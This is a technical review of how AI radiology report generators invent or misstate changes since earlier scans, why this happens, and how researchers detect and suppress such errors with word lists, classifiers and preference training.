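# Detecting false statements of change in AI-generated radiology reports

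## What a statement of change says and how it can be false

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical scans) describes a scan for the doctor who ordered it. When the patient has had an earlier scan, much of the report's value comes from comparing the two, for example to see whether the fluid around a lung has grown or a pneumonia is clearing. Researchers have built programs that write these reports directly from images, but the programs often get the comparison wrong. Some describe a finding as "unchanged" when given only one scan, and others report growth when given two scans that show shrinkage. Catching these errors needs its own methods, because the usual ways of grading a generated report mostly check which abnormalities it names.

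Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, particularly from MIMIC-CXR, a public set of about 227,000 reports with their images from one US hospital, but detection is needed for other scans too. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (Patel and Liu, 2026) observes that clinicians often order a brain scan to find out what has changed. Its brain MRI reports contain 6.2 change terms each, compared with 1.6 in the findings sections of MIMIC-CXR, so results from chest X-rays may not apply to them.

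### The report and the prior study

Under the 2025 revision of the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a report opens with the patient's details and the relevant clinical information. The body follows, with the findings (what the radiologist sees), and then the impression, which is the conclusion or diagnosis. Chest X-ray reports often also have a short line headed "Comparison" that identifies the earlier examination. The statements about change usually come further down. A made-up example:

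> Comparison: chest X-ray of two days earlier. Findings: Small right pleural effusion, decreased. Heart size is normal. Impression: Decreasing right pleural effusion.

A change statement is a claim that a named finding is new, worse, unchanged, better or resolved since a prior study. "Small right pleural effusion, decreased" contains one. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and the prior study in this example is the X-ray from two days earlier, together with its report.

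The College wants reports to include a comparison with earlier examinations "when appropriate and available". *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a review of six guidelines from professional bodies, found that five recommend including one.

Radiologists rely heavily on prior studies, and a report can depend on comparisons it doesn't mention. In *Consultation and citation rates for prior imaging studies and documents in radiology*, Haygood, Mullins and colleagues (2018) had an observer sit behind five radiologists at a US cancer centre while they worked. For 62 reports, the radiologists opened 198 earlier imaging studies, about 3.2 per report, and cited 58.6% of them. The sample is small, 11 of the reports were for X-rays, and cancer patients have unusually long imaging histories.

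A radiologist comparing two films also has to decide whether a difference between them reflects a change in the patient's condition or only in the conditions under which the films were taken. Many intensive-care patients are X-rayed lying down, with the X-ray source closer than usual. According to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, this magnifies the heart and makes effusions hard to tell from shadowing in the lung, and the depth of the patient's breath also changes the heart's apparent size. *Chest radiography practice in critically ill patients* adds that a higher ventilator pressure can make infiltrates (hazy patches in the lung) look as if they are resolving when they are not.

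When there are no earlier images to compare with, radiologist Leonard Berlin's *Comparing New Radiographs With Those Obtained Previously* recommends writing "previous radiographs are unavailable for comparison." Report generators could in principle write the same.

### What a generator does and how researchers score it

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation*, describe the common design. An image encoder turns the X-ray into a list of numbers, and a text decoder then writes the report one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If X stands for everything the model receives and r₁, r₂, … for the tokens of the report R, the model assigns the report the probability

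p(R) = p(r₁ | X) × p(r₂ | X, r₁) × p(r₃ | X, r₁, r₂) × …

and so on to the last token. The word "unchanged" is one more token in this product. Nothing in the formula ties it to the presence of an earlier scan in X.

The input X depends on the model. A single-image model receives only the current examination, sometimes with a note on why the doctor ordered it. A longitudinal model also receives a prior image, a prior report or both. Most longitudinal models take just the most recent prior study, though Zhou and colleagues list one that takes up to five. Models commonly generate the findings section of the report, and less often the impression.

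To test a generator, researchers run it on patients kept out of its training and compare each generated report with the reference report, which the radiologist wrote for the same examination. They score the match without using the images. Some scores count shared words, while others compare the medical content extracted from each report. For example, the widely used program CheXbert marks 14 categories in each report, nearly all of them chest findings, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned, and researchers then compare the marks.

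Three numbers recur in these comparisons. Suppose the reference report names four findings: effusion, edema (fluid in the lung tissue), an enlarged heart and atelectasis (a part of the lung that has collapsed). The generated report names effusion, atelectasis and pneumonia. Two of its three findings are right, so its precision is 2/3, or 0.67. It recovers two of the four reference findings, so its recall is 2/4, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

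F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average would be, so a generator can't get a high F1 by naming everything or almost nothing.

When classes differ greatly in size, researchers often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 of each class. This measure suits statements of change. *STRIVE*, a longitudinal system for chest X-rays (Maeng, Kang and Suk, 2026), has a test set whose reference reports contain 3,275 change statements, of which 2,219 are "stable" and only 87 "resolved". A generator that named every one of those findings and called each of them stable would be right 68% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.81 for "stable" and zero for the other four labels, giving a macro-F1 of 0.16, which better reflects its failure to detect any change.

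A reference report is a good but imperfect standard. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reproduces a classification of 1,269 errors made by radiologists, drawn from one US Army medical centre. Failure to consult prior imaging accounted for 5% of them, and uncritical reliance on the previous report for another 6%.

### Five labels and four kinds of failure

Maeng and colleagues sort change statements under five labels, and other researchers use much the same set:

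- **New**: the finding is present now and was absent before.
- **Increased**: it was there before and is now larger, more extensive or worse.
- **Stable**: it has not changed. "Similar" and "persistent" count as stable.
- **Decreased**: it is smaller or better but still there.
- **Resolved**: it was there before and has gone.

Some categories of change are hard to tell apart. Maeng and colleagues instruct their extraction program to label an effusion that is "resolving" as decreased and one that has "cleared" as resolved. Coarser schemes avoid this difficulty. In *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, Bannur, Hyland and colleagues (2023) released a test set with only three labels: improving, stable and worsening.

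A generated report can fail at comparison in four ways.

An invented comparison refers to a prior study that the model did not receive or that does not exist. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) gives an example generated by a model that received no prior study: "Small right pleural effusion, unchanged." Such a sentence may happen to be true if the patient has an earlier scan, but the model had no evidence for it.

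A direction error gives the wrong direction of change although the model had a prior study. For example, the right pleural effusion grew between the two scans, but the generated report reads "The right pleural effusion has decreased." Calling that effusion "stable" is also a direction error, because it is a false statement about how the two scans compare, though it is milder than a reversal. Maeng and colleagues would call it a missed progression, and they train their system with a reward that is lowest for outright reversals.

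In a missed change, the generated report leaves out a change that the reference report describes. For example, the radiologist wrote "The right pleural effusion has increased", and the model produced "There is a right pleural effusion", which is true but omits the increase.

In the fourth failure, the report gives the right direction of change but for the wrong finding or the wrong side. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) has an example in which the generated text correctly calls an infiltrate new but puts it in the wrong lung. The reference reads "New left lower lobe infiltrate", and the generated text reads "New right lower lobe infiltrate".

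A temporal hallucination is any statement of change in a generated report that the patient's images do not support. The term does not cover missed changes, which are omissions.

Published error lists classify false statements of change differently, which affects what their counts include. *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) describes the six categories that radiologists used to annotate ReXVal, a set of 200 generated chest X-ray reports. Two of these categories cover mentioning a comparison that the reference report lacks and omitting a comparison that describes a change. No category covers a change reported in the wrong direction, so an annotator would have to record that error as an unsupported comparison, an omitted one, or both. The scheme used in *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides errors of comparison or progression into omissions, fabrications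 and inaccuracies, and a wrong direction fits under inaccuracies. An infiltrate reported on the wrong side would more naturally count as a location error, so a tally of comparison errors could miss it.

Both schemes treat the reference report as the truth. This is reasonable for a direction error, where the two reports contradict each other, but less reasonable when the generated report contains a comparison that the reference lacks, since the radiologist may have seen that a finding was stable and not written it down.

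### Why one image is not enough

Anyone trained to read chest X-rays can check "small right pleural effusion" against a single film, but checking "the right pleural effusion has decreased" also requires an earlier one. Bannur and colleagues give the example "Pneumonia is improving", which, without the prior image, could apply to any X-ray that shows pneumonia.

It follows that a report can name every finding correctly and still be wrong about the course of the illness. Take these two reports:

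> Reference: "The right pleural effusion has increased. The left basal atelectasis is unchanged."
>
> Generated: "The right pleural effusion is unchanged. The left basal atelectasis has increased."

"Basal" means at the bottom of the lung. The generated report has the right two findings on the right sides, and it uses the same words of change as the reference, but it attaches them to the wrong findings, so both change statements are false. A doctor who reads it would stop worrying about the growing effusion and start worrying about the atelectasis, which is not growing.

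CheXbert should give these two reports identical marks, because its categories cover which findings are present but not the direction of change. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Libra*, raise this as a general weakness of the clinical scores in common use. Maeng and colleagues show that a system can get much worse at describing change without getting worse at naming findings. When they removed the component of their system that decides how each finding has changed, the F1 for naming findings barely moved, from 0.620 to 0.622, while agreement with the reference reports on the direction of change fell from 0.394 to 0.148.

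The results for brain MRI are similar, and perhaps more extreme. Patel and Liu made two kinds of altered copies of reports, one with false changes and one with harmless rewording. A score based on matching medical terms ranked the copies with false changes above the reworded ones in more than 99% of comparisons.

### What a false comparison can lead to

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, warn that a false "stable" can delay needed treatment and that a false "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures. They did not count harmed patients, but clinical sources make both predictions plausible.

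Berlin describes a malpractice case over a delayed diagnosis, in which no AI was involved. A 57-year-old woman with a cough and fever had a chest X-ray, which a radiologist read as pneumonia in the left mid-lung. Three months later the symptoms came back. A second radiologist saw a patch in the left lower lobe and again reported pneumonia, without mentioning the earlier film. That film was in the hospital basement, and getting it would have taken nearly a day. He had read the old report, and because it placed the pneumonia in a different part of the lung, he assumed that the first patch had gone. Nine months later, the patch had grown and the diagnosis was lung cancer, which had already spread. The woman died four months after that. Her lawyers argued that comparing the two films would have shown one patch getting larger, and the insurer settled for $1.5 million. The settlement does not prove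 that the comparison would have saved her. But the case shows that leaving the word "increased" out of a report may delay a cancer diagnosis, and that a radiologist can go wrong by relying on the prior report without the prior image.

The evidence that false statements of change lead to overtreatment is more indirect. *Integrative Volume Status Assessment* reports that doctors commonly base decisions about diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid, on whether a chest X-ray shows edema. It cites an intensive-care study in which X-ray findings led to a change of therapy in 66% of patients. A false "edema has worsened" could therefore plausibly lead a doctor to give a higher dose to a patient who does not need it. However, how often X-rays change treatment is open to dispute. *Chest radiography practice in critically ill patients* holds that routine daily X-rays seldom do.

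Not every false comparison is dangerous. Huang and colleagues asked two radiologists to rate the errors in generated reports, and gave "invalid comparison" its own grade, one step above "no error" and below errors that call for no action. The grade was meant for stray references to prior studies, and if the same line contained another error, the radiologists rated that one instead. This leniency seems right for "stable heart size" in a patient with a normal heart. It is hard to extend to direction errors, because the radiologists had only the current study's images and could not check whether an effusion called stable had grown.

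## Why report generators state changes that did not happen

Researchers train report generators to imitate radiologists, who often compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones. A single-image model therefore learns from sentences that compare two scans while receiving only one of them. This mismatch is the usual explanation for invented comparisons, but it can't account for every false statement of change, because longitudinal models also receive a prior study and still get the direction of change wrong.

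### Comparison phrases as a habit of style

During training, the model works through a radiologist's report one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives probability p to the token the radiologist wrote, the loss at that point is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

Suppose a thousand training films show much the same small effusion, which radiologists called "unchanged" in 600 reports, "increased" in 250 and "decreased" in 150. A model that also received the earlier films could learn to tell these groups apart. With only the current films it can't, even if its training works as intended, because those films don't show what changed. It reaches the lowest average loss by assigning the three words probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, their frequencies in the reports. Many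 systems then use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so they write "unchanged" in every report on such a film, though radiologists used it in only 60% of the training reports.

In 2023, Bannur and colleagues measured how much different kinds of words depend on the earlier image. They had trained their model, BioViL-T, on current films together with the prior film wherever one existed. They then hid one word at a time in radiologists' sentences and had the model predict it twice, with and without the prior film. For each word w they computed

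Δ(w) = loss without the prior image − loss with the prior image

and averaged it over the sentences that contain w. A positive value means that the prior image helped. If the model gave "improving" a probability of 0.2 without the prior film and 0.4 with it, the difference would be 1.61 − 0.92 = 0.69, using natural logarithms. The researchers treated each sentence separately, so that another sentence in the same report couldn't give the answer away.

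A radiologist sorted 931 words into eleven categories, such as anatomy, findings, size and progression. When a model had to fill in a missing word in a radiologist's sentence, hiding the prior image worsened its predictions far more for progression words than for any other category. Predictions worsened most for "persist", "improving", "remains", "unchanged" and "residual". This task is easier than writing a report, since the rest of the sentence often reveals that the radiologist is making a comparison, but the model still needed the prior image for these words.

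Some invented comparisons clearly imitate the training reports. Bannur and colleagues show a case in which the radiologist wrote "No previous images." For the same case, BioViL, an older single-image model, produced "In comparison with the study of _, there is little change". The curators of MIMIC-CXR had replaced dates with blanks to protect patients' privacy, and the model reproduced a blank along with the phrase.

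*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) gives similar examples from three single-image systems. One of them, CXR-RePaiR, retrieves whole reports or sentences from the training set instead of composing its own, choosing those whose numerical representation best matches the new film. Its comparisons are therefore ones that radiologists made about other patients.

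Li and colleagues call comparative language a "stylistic default", and their experiment gives this some support. They took pairs of reports that differed in whether they mentioned the patient's imaging history, and measured how the internal activations of the model BiomedGPT differed between the two versions. They then shifted the activations away from those of the history-mentioning version while the model wrote. A classifier's average estimate that the text referred to earlier scans fell from 0.24 to 0.19, while the macro-F1 for naming findings rose from 0.22 to 0.32. If the comparison phrases had depended closely on what the model detected in the film, suppressing them should have made the findings less accurate. However, the classifier's estimate fell by only about a fifth, and a second model, LLaVA-Med, was harder to steer.

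### How many training reports make comparisons

Published figures for MIMIC-CXR range from about 40% to over 76%. They differ because the researchers counted different things, sometimes in different reports.

| Count by | What counts | Which reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | Any of 18 keywords, such as "change", "prior" or "again" | All of MIMIC-CXR | 76.3% |
| Bannur and colleagues | A progression label in the Chest ImaGenome dataset | All of MIMIC-CXR | About 40% |
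| Maeng and colleagues | A change statement about one of 13 categories of finding | Studies with a prior study and a findings section | 55.0% (training), 56.2% (validation), 67.5% (test) |

The highest figure comes from Li and colleagues, who write that over 76% of the reports in the training corpus refer to earlier exams, citing a keyword count by Ramesh and colleagues. Ramesh and colleagues found at least one of 18 keywords in 173,822 reports. The most common, "change", appeared in 105,244, but they warn that it does not always refer to an earlier scan. "Emphysematous change", for example, describes damaged lung tissue. Other keywords can appear in sentences that mention an earlier film without stating a change. The list also leaves out "new" and "resolved", so it will miss some real change statements. On balance, 76.3% is probably too high as an estimate of how many reports state a change.

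The size of MIMIC-CXR supports this. Zhou and colleagues say it contains 227,835 reports from 63,478 patients. Each patient's first examination has no prior study in the set, so at most about 164,000 reports can have one. The keyword count exceeds that by more than 9,000. In those reports, either the keyword wasn't a comparison or the radiologist was comparing with a scan outside the set, such as a CT. No model trained on MIMIC-CXR alone could have received that scan.

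The 40% figure comes from Chest ImaGenome, a collection of labels that a program extracted from the MIMIC-CXR reports. A report counts only if the program found a direction of change for at least one of the findings it covers. This count is closer to what matters here, but it misses changes in other findings and changes that the program failed to recognise.

Maeng and colleagues used a language model to extract change statements and told it to ignore stock phrases that mention a comparison but no change in a finding. Their shares are still higher than 40%, I expect partly because every study in their dataset, Longitudinal-MIMIC, has a prior study.

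The test patients also had more follow-up, with 7.7 studies each against 3.5 in training, which may explain why their reports state changes more often.

Even by the lowest count, about two in five training reports describe a change that a single film can't show. Longitudinal models have a smaller version of the same problem. Zhou and colleagues show a report that compares the current film with several earlier ones, but most longitudinal models receive only the most recent earlier film.

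### "Stable" is the safe guess

Maeng and colleagues sorted the 3,275 change statements in their test reports as follows:

| Label | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 2,219 | 67.8% |
| Increased | 410 | 12.5% |
| Decreased | 384 | 11.7% |
| New | 175 | 5.3% |
| Resolved | 87 | 2.7% |

A model with no information about the earlier scan is more than five times as likely to match the radiologist's label by choosing "stable" as by choosing any other option. This is partly because the counting rules treat "no new" as stable.

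Existing systems do best on the common label, "stable". Across the ten that Maeng and colleagues compared with their own, F1 ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 for "stable" and never exceeded 0.13 for any other label. Nine of the ten recovered none of the 87 "resolved" statements. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) likewise reports a substantial gap in performance between sentences about unchanged findings and those about improved or worsened ones. Systems may be guessing the common label, but the gap could also arise because they have fewer examples of rare labels to learn from.

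The most common type of change can differ from one finding to another. In the labelled image pairs that Bannur and colleagues used to train a classifier of change, 53% of the pleural effusions were stable, but 59% of the pneumonias were worsening. A model that guessed by frequency alone would tend to call effusions stable and pneumonias worse, so this kind of guessing can cause both false reassurance and false alarms.

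Some systems use a rule to fill in a missing judgement about change. In STRIVE, by Maeng and colleagues, one component determines whether a finding is present and another determines how it has changed. If the first marks a finding as present and the second does not assign a change label, a fixed rule labels the finding "stable". The researchers reason that a finding on the current film must have some status relative to the earlier one, and that "stable" is the only label that asserts no change. But "stable" is still a claim about two films, and a doctor would take it for the result of a comparison.

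### Scores that reward a guess

Researchers score generated reports against radiologists' reports, so a model can score higher by including comparisons it has no basis for. For example, if the score is the F1 of shared words, a model that describes an effusion can raise its score by adding a guess that the effusion is unchanged.

| Reference sentence | Score for "Small right pleural effusion" | Score for "Small right pleural effusion is unchanged" |
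|---|---|---|
| Small right pleural effusion is unchanged | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Small right pleural effusion is increased | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Small right pleural effusion | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The guess scores higher than the plain description in the first two rows. In the second row it does so despite being false, because it shares the word "is" with the reference. It scores lower only when the radiologist made no comparison. If 68% of the comparisons are "unchanged" and the rest are scored as in the second row, guessing gives a higher average score once radiologists compare in about 58% of such sentences. Scores in actual use are more complicated, but those that count shared words have the same basic weakness.

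Ramesh and colleagues had this problem when testing a system trained on text without comparisons. To score it fairly, they had a radiologist and two medical students edit the references in a test set of 2,192 studies. The editors could not always just delete phrases. "Heart size is stable" doesn't indicate whether the heart is normal, so they had to replace it with a description of the heart's current state. A model that correctly described the heart's size would have scored lower against the original sentence for leaving out "stable".

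Scores designed to measure change can also reward guesses. Bannur and colleagues tested models on temporal entity matching (TEM), which compares the words that describe change. A model without any prior study scored 13.8, against 17.5 for one with both the prior image and the prior report. Maeng and colleagues introduced a stricter score, Longitudinal Change Concordance (LCC), which matches each change to its finding. Yet among the ten existing systems, the highest LCC for direction of change, 0.193, went to MedRAX, which receives a single film and so invented every comparison it made. The best longitudinal systems, which had a prior study, scored 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

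LCC checks whether each change in the reference report also appears in the generated one, so extra change statements do not lower the score. In one published STRIVE example, the radiologist reported a small right effusion with atelectasis and gave no direction of change for either. STRIVE described the atelectasis as improved and the effusion as unchanged. Both statements may be true, but LCC would give the same score if they were false.

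These scores can influence the models as well as the rankings. Bannur and colleagues, for example, saved several versions of their report generator during training and kept the one that scored best on a validation set. Where the scores favour guessing, selecting a model this way will tend to favour versions that guess. The size of this effect is unclear because none of these experiments compares otherwise identical models selected with and without such scores.

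### Leaning on the prior report

A longitudinal model that receives a prior report can rely on it instead of comparing the two images. The report already names the patient's findings in the vocabulary the model has to produce, whereas comparing the images requires detecting a difference that may be small. When Bannur and colleagues withheld one input at a time, scores fell slightly more without the prior report than without the prior image. They suggest that the report gives a clearer signal because it summarises the image.

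The shortcut can produce a false statement even when the prior report was correct. Suppose Monday's report contains the sentence "The effusion has increased", meaning since Sunday. If a model copies that sentence into Wednesday's report, it becomes a claim about the change from Monday to Wednesday, when the effusion may have shrunk. Similarly, Bannur and colleagues left prior reports out of the first stage of training because those reports may refer to a still earlier study.

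*Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* provides the most detailed test of what each input contributes. It scores change statements with the Matthews correlation coefficient, averaged over the classes. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The full model reached 0.236. Without any scans it still reached 0.158, so text alone was enough for about two-thirds of the score. Copying the prior report scored only 0.032, so the model must have been using the earlier text to predict what would come next.

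Removing only the prior scan did not significantly change the score (0.226), but it raised recall for worsened cases from 0.446 to 0.506. The researchers suggest that a model comparing the current scan with a written description may mistake lesions that were already there for progression. This would lead to false statements of worsening, although higher recall alone doesn't show that such statements increased.

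The same study has evidence that the model does use the scans. When the researchers swapped the current and prior scans, its ability to tell worsening from improvement fell from 0.714 to 0.409, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A model that ignored the order of the scans would not have dropped below chance. Replacing the prior scan with a copy of the current one gave a score of 0.632, close to the 0.646 of a model that never received a prior scan. The images therefore help the model identify the direction of change, even though much of its overall score comes from the text. It is uncertain whether images and text contribute in similar proportions for chest X-rays, because the MRI reports contain far more language about change.

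*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that models reading chest X-rays were much more likely to follow misleading text than a misleading image. It asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose the main finding on a current film from 12 options, first from the film alone and then with a prior report that a radiologist had rewritten to suggest a different, plausible finding. With the altered report, on average 60.9% of the initially correct answers became wrong, and about 65% of those errors named the finding that the report suggested. When the models were instead given a prior film from another patient, chosen to show the misleading finding, 35.7% of correct answers became wrong, and only 18% of those errors named that finding.

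The test covered current findings, not change, but a model that follows the old report in saying that a cleared pneumonia is still there could easily call it "unchanged". The percentages need some caution because the models were right on only 8% to 36% of the films to begin with, so some of the correct answers were probably luck, and the models had no option to decline. In a small trial with GPT-5.5, warning the model about possible conflicts in the prompt reduced the errors.

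Models also make weak use of images when they have no prior report to use. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about single chest X-rays. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with one that had the opposite label, four models left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged. Another model answered yes whatever the X-ray showed.

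When given a series of films, a model may also assume how the patient's condition changed instead of working it out from the images. *CheXthought* (2026) presented studies from the same patient in the correct order, in reverse and in random order. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, described the change correctly in 59% of cases when the studies were in order, 24% when they were reversed and 43% when they were random. The paper's own model was correct in 95%, 87% and 80% of cases. The gap between the two models suggests that much of this weakness comes from training, and that better training can reduce it.

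## Detecting comparisons with an earlier scan that was never supplied

A single-image model has no earlier scan to compare with, so every change statement it generates is unsupported. A tester who knows what the model received can detect these invented comparisons by reading the generated report, without a reference report or a look at the X-ray.

### How the test works

The tester runs the generator on current examinations alone, then uses a detector to flag each sentence that compares the scan with an earlier one. The result is either the share of reports with at least one such sentence or the average number per report. The average can make comparisons seem more widespread than they are, because one report may contain several. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, measured a model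 that averaged 1.34 such sentences per report, but only 52% of its reports contained any, so the affected reports had about 2.6 each.

The tester has to record text inputs as well as images, because the text can mention earlier scans. *CCD* (2025) gives an example of a prompt that refers to previous chest X-rays when the model has only a single frontal view. Banerjee and colleagues included the "Comparison" line of the radiologist's report in their prompts when available, so some prompts named a prior study that the model couldn't see. A statement that the effusion has grown is unsupported whether or not the prompt mentions an earlier scan. But if the doctor's request mentions a catheter just placed in a neck vein, the model has some basis for calling the catheter new.

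### Word lists, classifiers and language models

The usual detector is a list of words. Banerjee and colleagues worked with radiologists to choose 43 word fragments, including "unchanged", "again" and "compar", and counted every sentence that contained at least one. To check the list, a radiologist or a radiology resident counted the comparisons in 165 generated reports. The list's count matched the human count in 135 reports, was higher in 22 and was lower in 8. Its average was 0.76 per report, against 0.63 for the human readers. Some of the excess probably comes from fragments such as "lower", which also matches "left lower lobe".

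A trained classifier can use the whole sentence. Ramesh and colleagues built one called FilBERT by fine-tuning BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, on 103 reports from which they had removed the comparisons by hand. It was right on 90.7% of held-out examples, with 5.55% false alarms and 3.70% misses. Three false alarms and two misses among 54 examples would give these percentages, so the test set may have been very small. The researchers also chose reports with unusually many comparisons, so a larger share of FilBERT's alarms would be false in ordinary reports, where comparisons are rarer.

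The third option is to use a general language model. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 sort each sentence by whether none, part or all of it depended on an earlier scan. In 19,806 training reports, it marked 49,059 sentences as partly or wholly dependent, and 98% of these also contained one of the 43 fragments. However, it marked another 10,583 sentences that contained a fragment as not dependent, which was 18% of all the sentences the word list caught. Some of these were probably false alarms by the list, but the researchers conclude that GPT-4 missed many real comparisons. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models would probably do better. None of these studies compares all three kinds of detector on the same sentences, so it is hard to say how much a language model improves on a good word list.

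Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, tried a method that does not depend on particular words. They had the model generate ten more reports for the same X-ray and measured how well these agreed with the original, expecting unfounded claims to vary more. Discarding the least consistent reports lowered the share that mentioned a prior study, while discarding reports at random did not. However, a stock phrase can recur in every sample and so look certain. With one generator, the sentence that varied most was the least accurate in 82.9% of reports, but the sentence that varied least was the most accurate in only 59.1%.

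### Phrases that are hard to classify

Whether a phrase counts as an invented comparison can depend on which list of terms is used. The table shows the results for five short phrases under a literal application of three lists: the 43 fragments, the 33 terms from *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, and the 30 cue phrases from Li and colleagues' steering experiment.

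| Phrase | Does it compare? | 43 fragments | 33 terms | 30 cue phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effusion again seen" | Yes | Flagged | Missed | Flagged |
| "New line placement" | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Missed |
| "No new consolidation" | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Missed |
| "Postoperative changes" | No | Flagged | Passed | Passed |
| "No previous images" | No | Flagged | Flagged | Separate list for negative phrases |

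"Again seen" implies that an earlier scan showed the same finding. *CheXTemporal* (2026), a dataset of changes in chest X-rays, instructs its labelling model to treat the phrase as "stable". The comparison is easy to remove, since deleting "again" leaves a statement about the current film.

In the phrase "new line placement," "line" means a catheter or similar tube. A single film can show the tube but not when it was inserted, so the phrase is an invented comparison unless the model's text inputs mention the procedure.

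"No new consolidation" could mean that the lungs are clear or that an old consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) is still there. A detector should flag the phrase even though it sounds like a plain negative. An editor can't safely fix it by deleting "new", because "no consolidation" may be false.

"Postoperative changes" describes the traces of surgery on the current film, and "emphysematous change" also describes the current film, so neither phrase is a comparison with an earlier scan. "Increased" can also mean more than normal, as in the caption "increased pulmonary vascularity" for a single film in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

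Berlin recommends writing something close to "No previous images" when there is no earlier scan to compare with. A word list that flags "previous" counts this honest statement as a hallucination, and researchers who train a model to lower that count will discourage the model from writing it.

### Deleting comparisons from the training reports

Single-image models pick up comparison phrases from radiologists' reports, so one remedy is to remove those phrases before training. Ramesh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in 2022. In the first, FilBERT picked out sentences with comparisons and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the second, a classifier called GILBERT marked each word or piece of a word as "keep" or "remove". GILBERT's removals matched a human editor's with an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for the rewriting method. GILBERT was also cheaper. Running GPT-3 on the whole of MIMIC-CXR would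 have cost an estimated $92,000, or $16,560 with FilBERT as a filter.

The researchers ran GILBERT on 226,759 reports and released the result as *CXR-PRO* (2022). By their count, instances of the 18 comparison keywords fell 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. "Again" fell from 8,171 to 247, but "removal", as in the removal of a chest tube, fell only from 6,445 to 6,048. Cutting words without rewriting also damaged some sentences. "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" lost both its verb and its comparison, and a warning that a "recurrence of malignancy" could not be excluded became "of malignancy cannot be excluded".

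They then retrained the retrieval system CXR-RePaiR on the edited reports. Its best BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning to the hand-edited test references, rose slightly, from 0.229 to 0.235. The 68% figure is for the training reports, but the paper gives no rate of invented comparisons for the system's own output, only overall scores and examples.

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) reports that a pattern-matching program found references to earlier studies in 43.0% of the reports the paper's model generated. The researchers deleted every training sentence that the program flagged and trained again, which cut the references by 99.8%. The F1 for naming findings fell by 4.0%, presumably because the deleted sentences also described current findings. The 99.8% is probably slightly too high, since the researchers used the same program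 to select the deletions and measure the result. Any phrase the program missed would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the output.

### Training a model to prefer reports without comparisons

To correct a model that had already learned to make comparisons, Banerjee and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The worse answer was a radiologist's original report, and the better one was the same report after GPT-4 had removed comparisons. For example, GPT-4 changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" and deleted "Cardiac size is unchanged".

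Let x be the image and prompt, y⁺ the edited report and y⁻ the original. Let π be the model in training and π₀ its starting version. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls when the model makes the edited report more likely, relative to where it started, than the original.

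Most sentences in the two reports are identical, and the standard loss also penalizes the model for these shared sentences in the original report. The researchers therefore tried multiplying the log-probabilities of sentences without comparisons by a weight γ. With γ = 1 all sentences count equally, and with γ = 0 only the edited ones count.

| Training | Comparing sentences per report | Reports with any | RadGraph F1 | Reports with a major error (33 studies) |
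|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 1.34 | 52% | 0.201 | 64% |
| Ordinary training on edited reports | 1.28 | 56% | 0.260 | 61% |
| Preference training, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27% | 0.194 | 64% |
| Preference training, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 21% | 0.175 | 85% |
| Preference training, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25% | 0.197 | 70% |

RadGraph F1 measures agreement with the reference report on clinical terms and the relations between them. The last column comes from human readers who did not know which model had produced each report. The setting with the fewest comparisons had the most reports with major errors, 28 of 33, compared with 21 for the starting model. A difference of seven reports is weak evidence, but the lower RadGraph score also suggests that this setting made the reports worse. The other two settings cut comparisons to less than a third with little apparent loss of quality, so they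 look like the better choice.

Ordinary training on the edited reports barely reduced invented comparisons, perhaps because many comparisons remained in the reports. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of them, and the edited reports still contained an average of 1.17 flagged sentences each. A model that imitated these reports well would produce about that many, and this one produced 1.28. The researchers conclude that better data alone can't suppress invented comparisons. However, sentence deletion almost completely succeeded in 2023, which also suggests that data can be enough when the cleaning is thorough.

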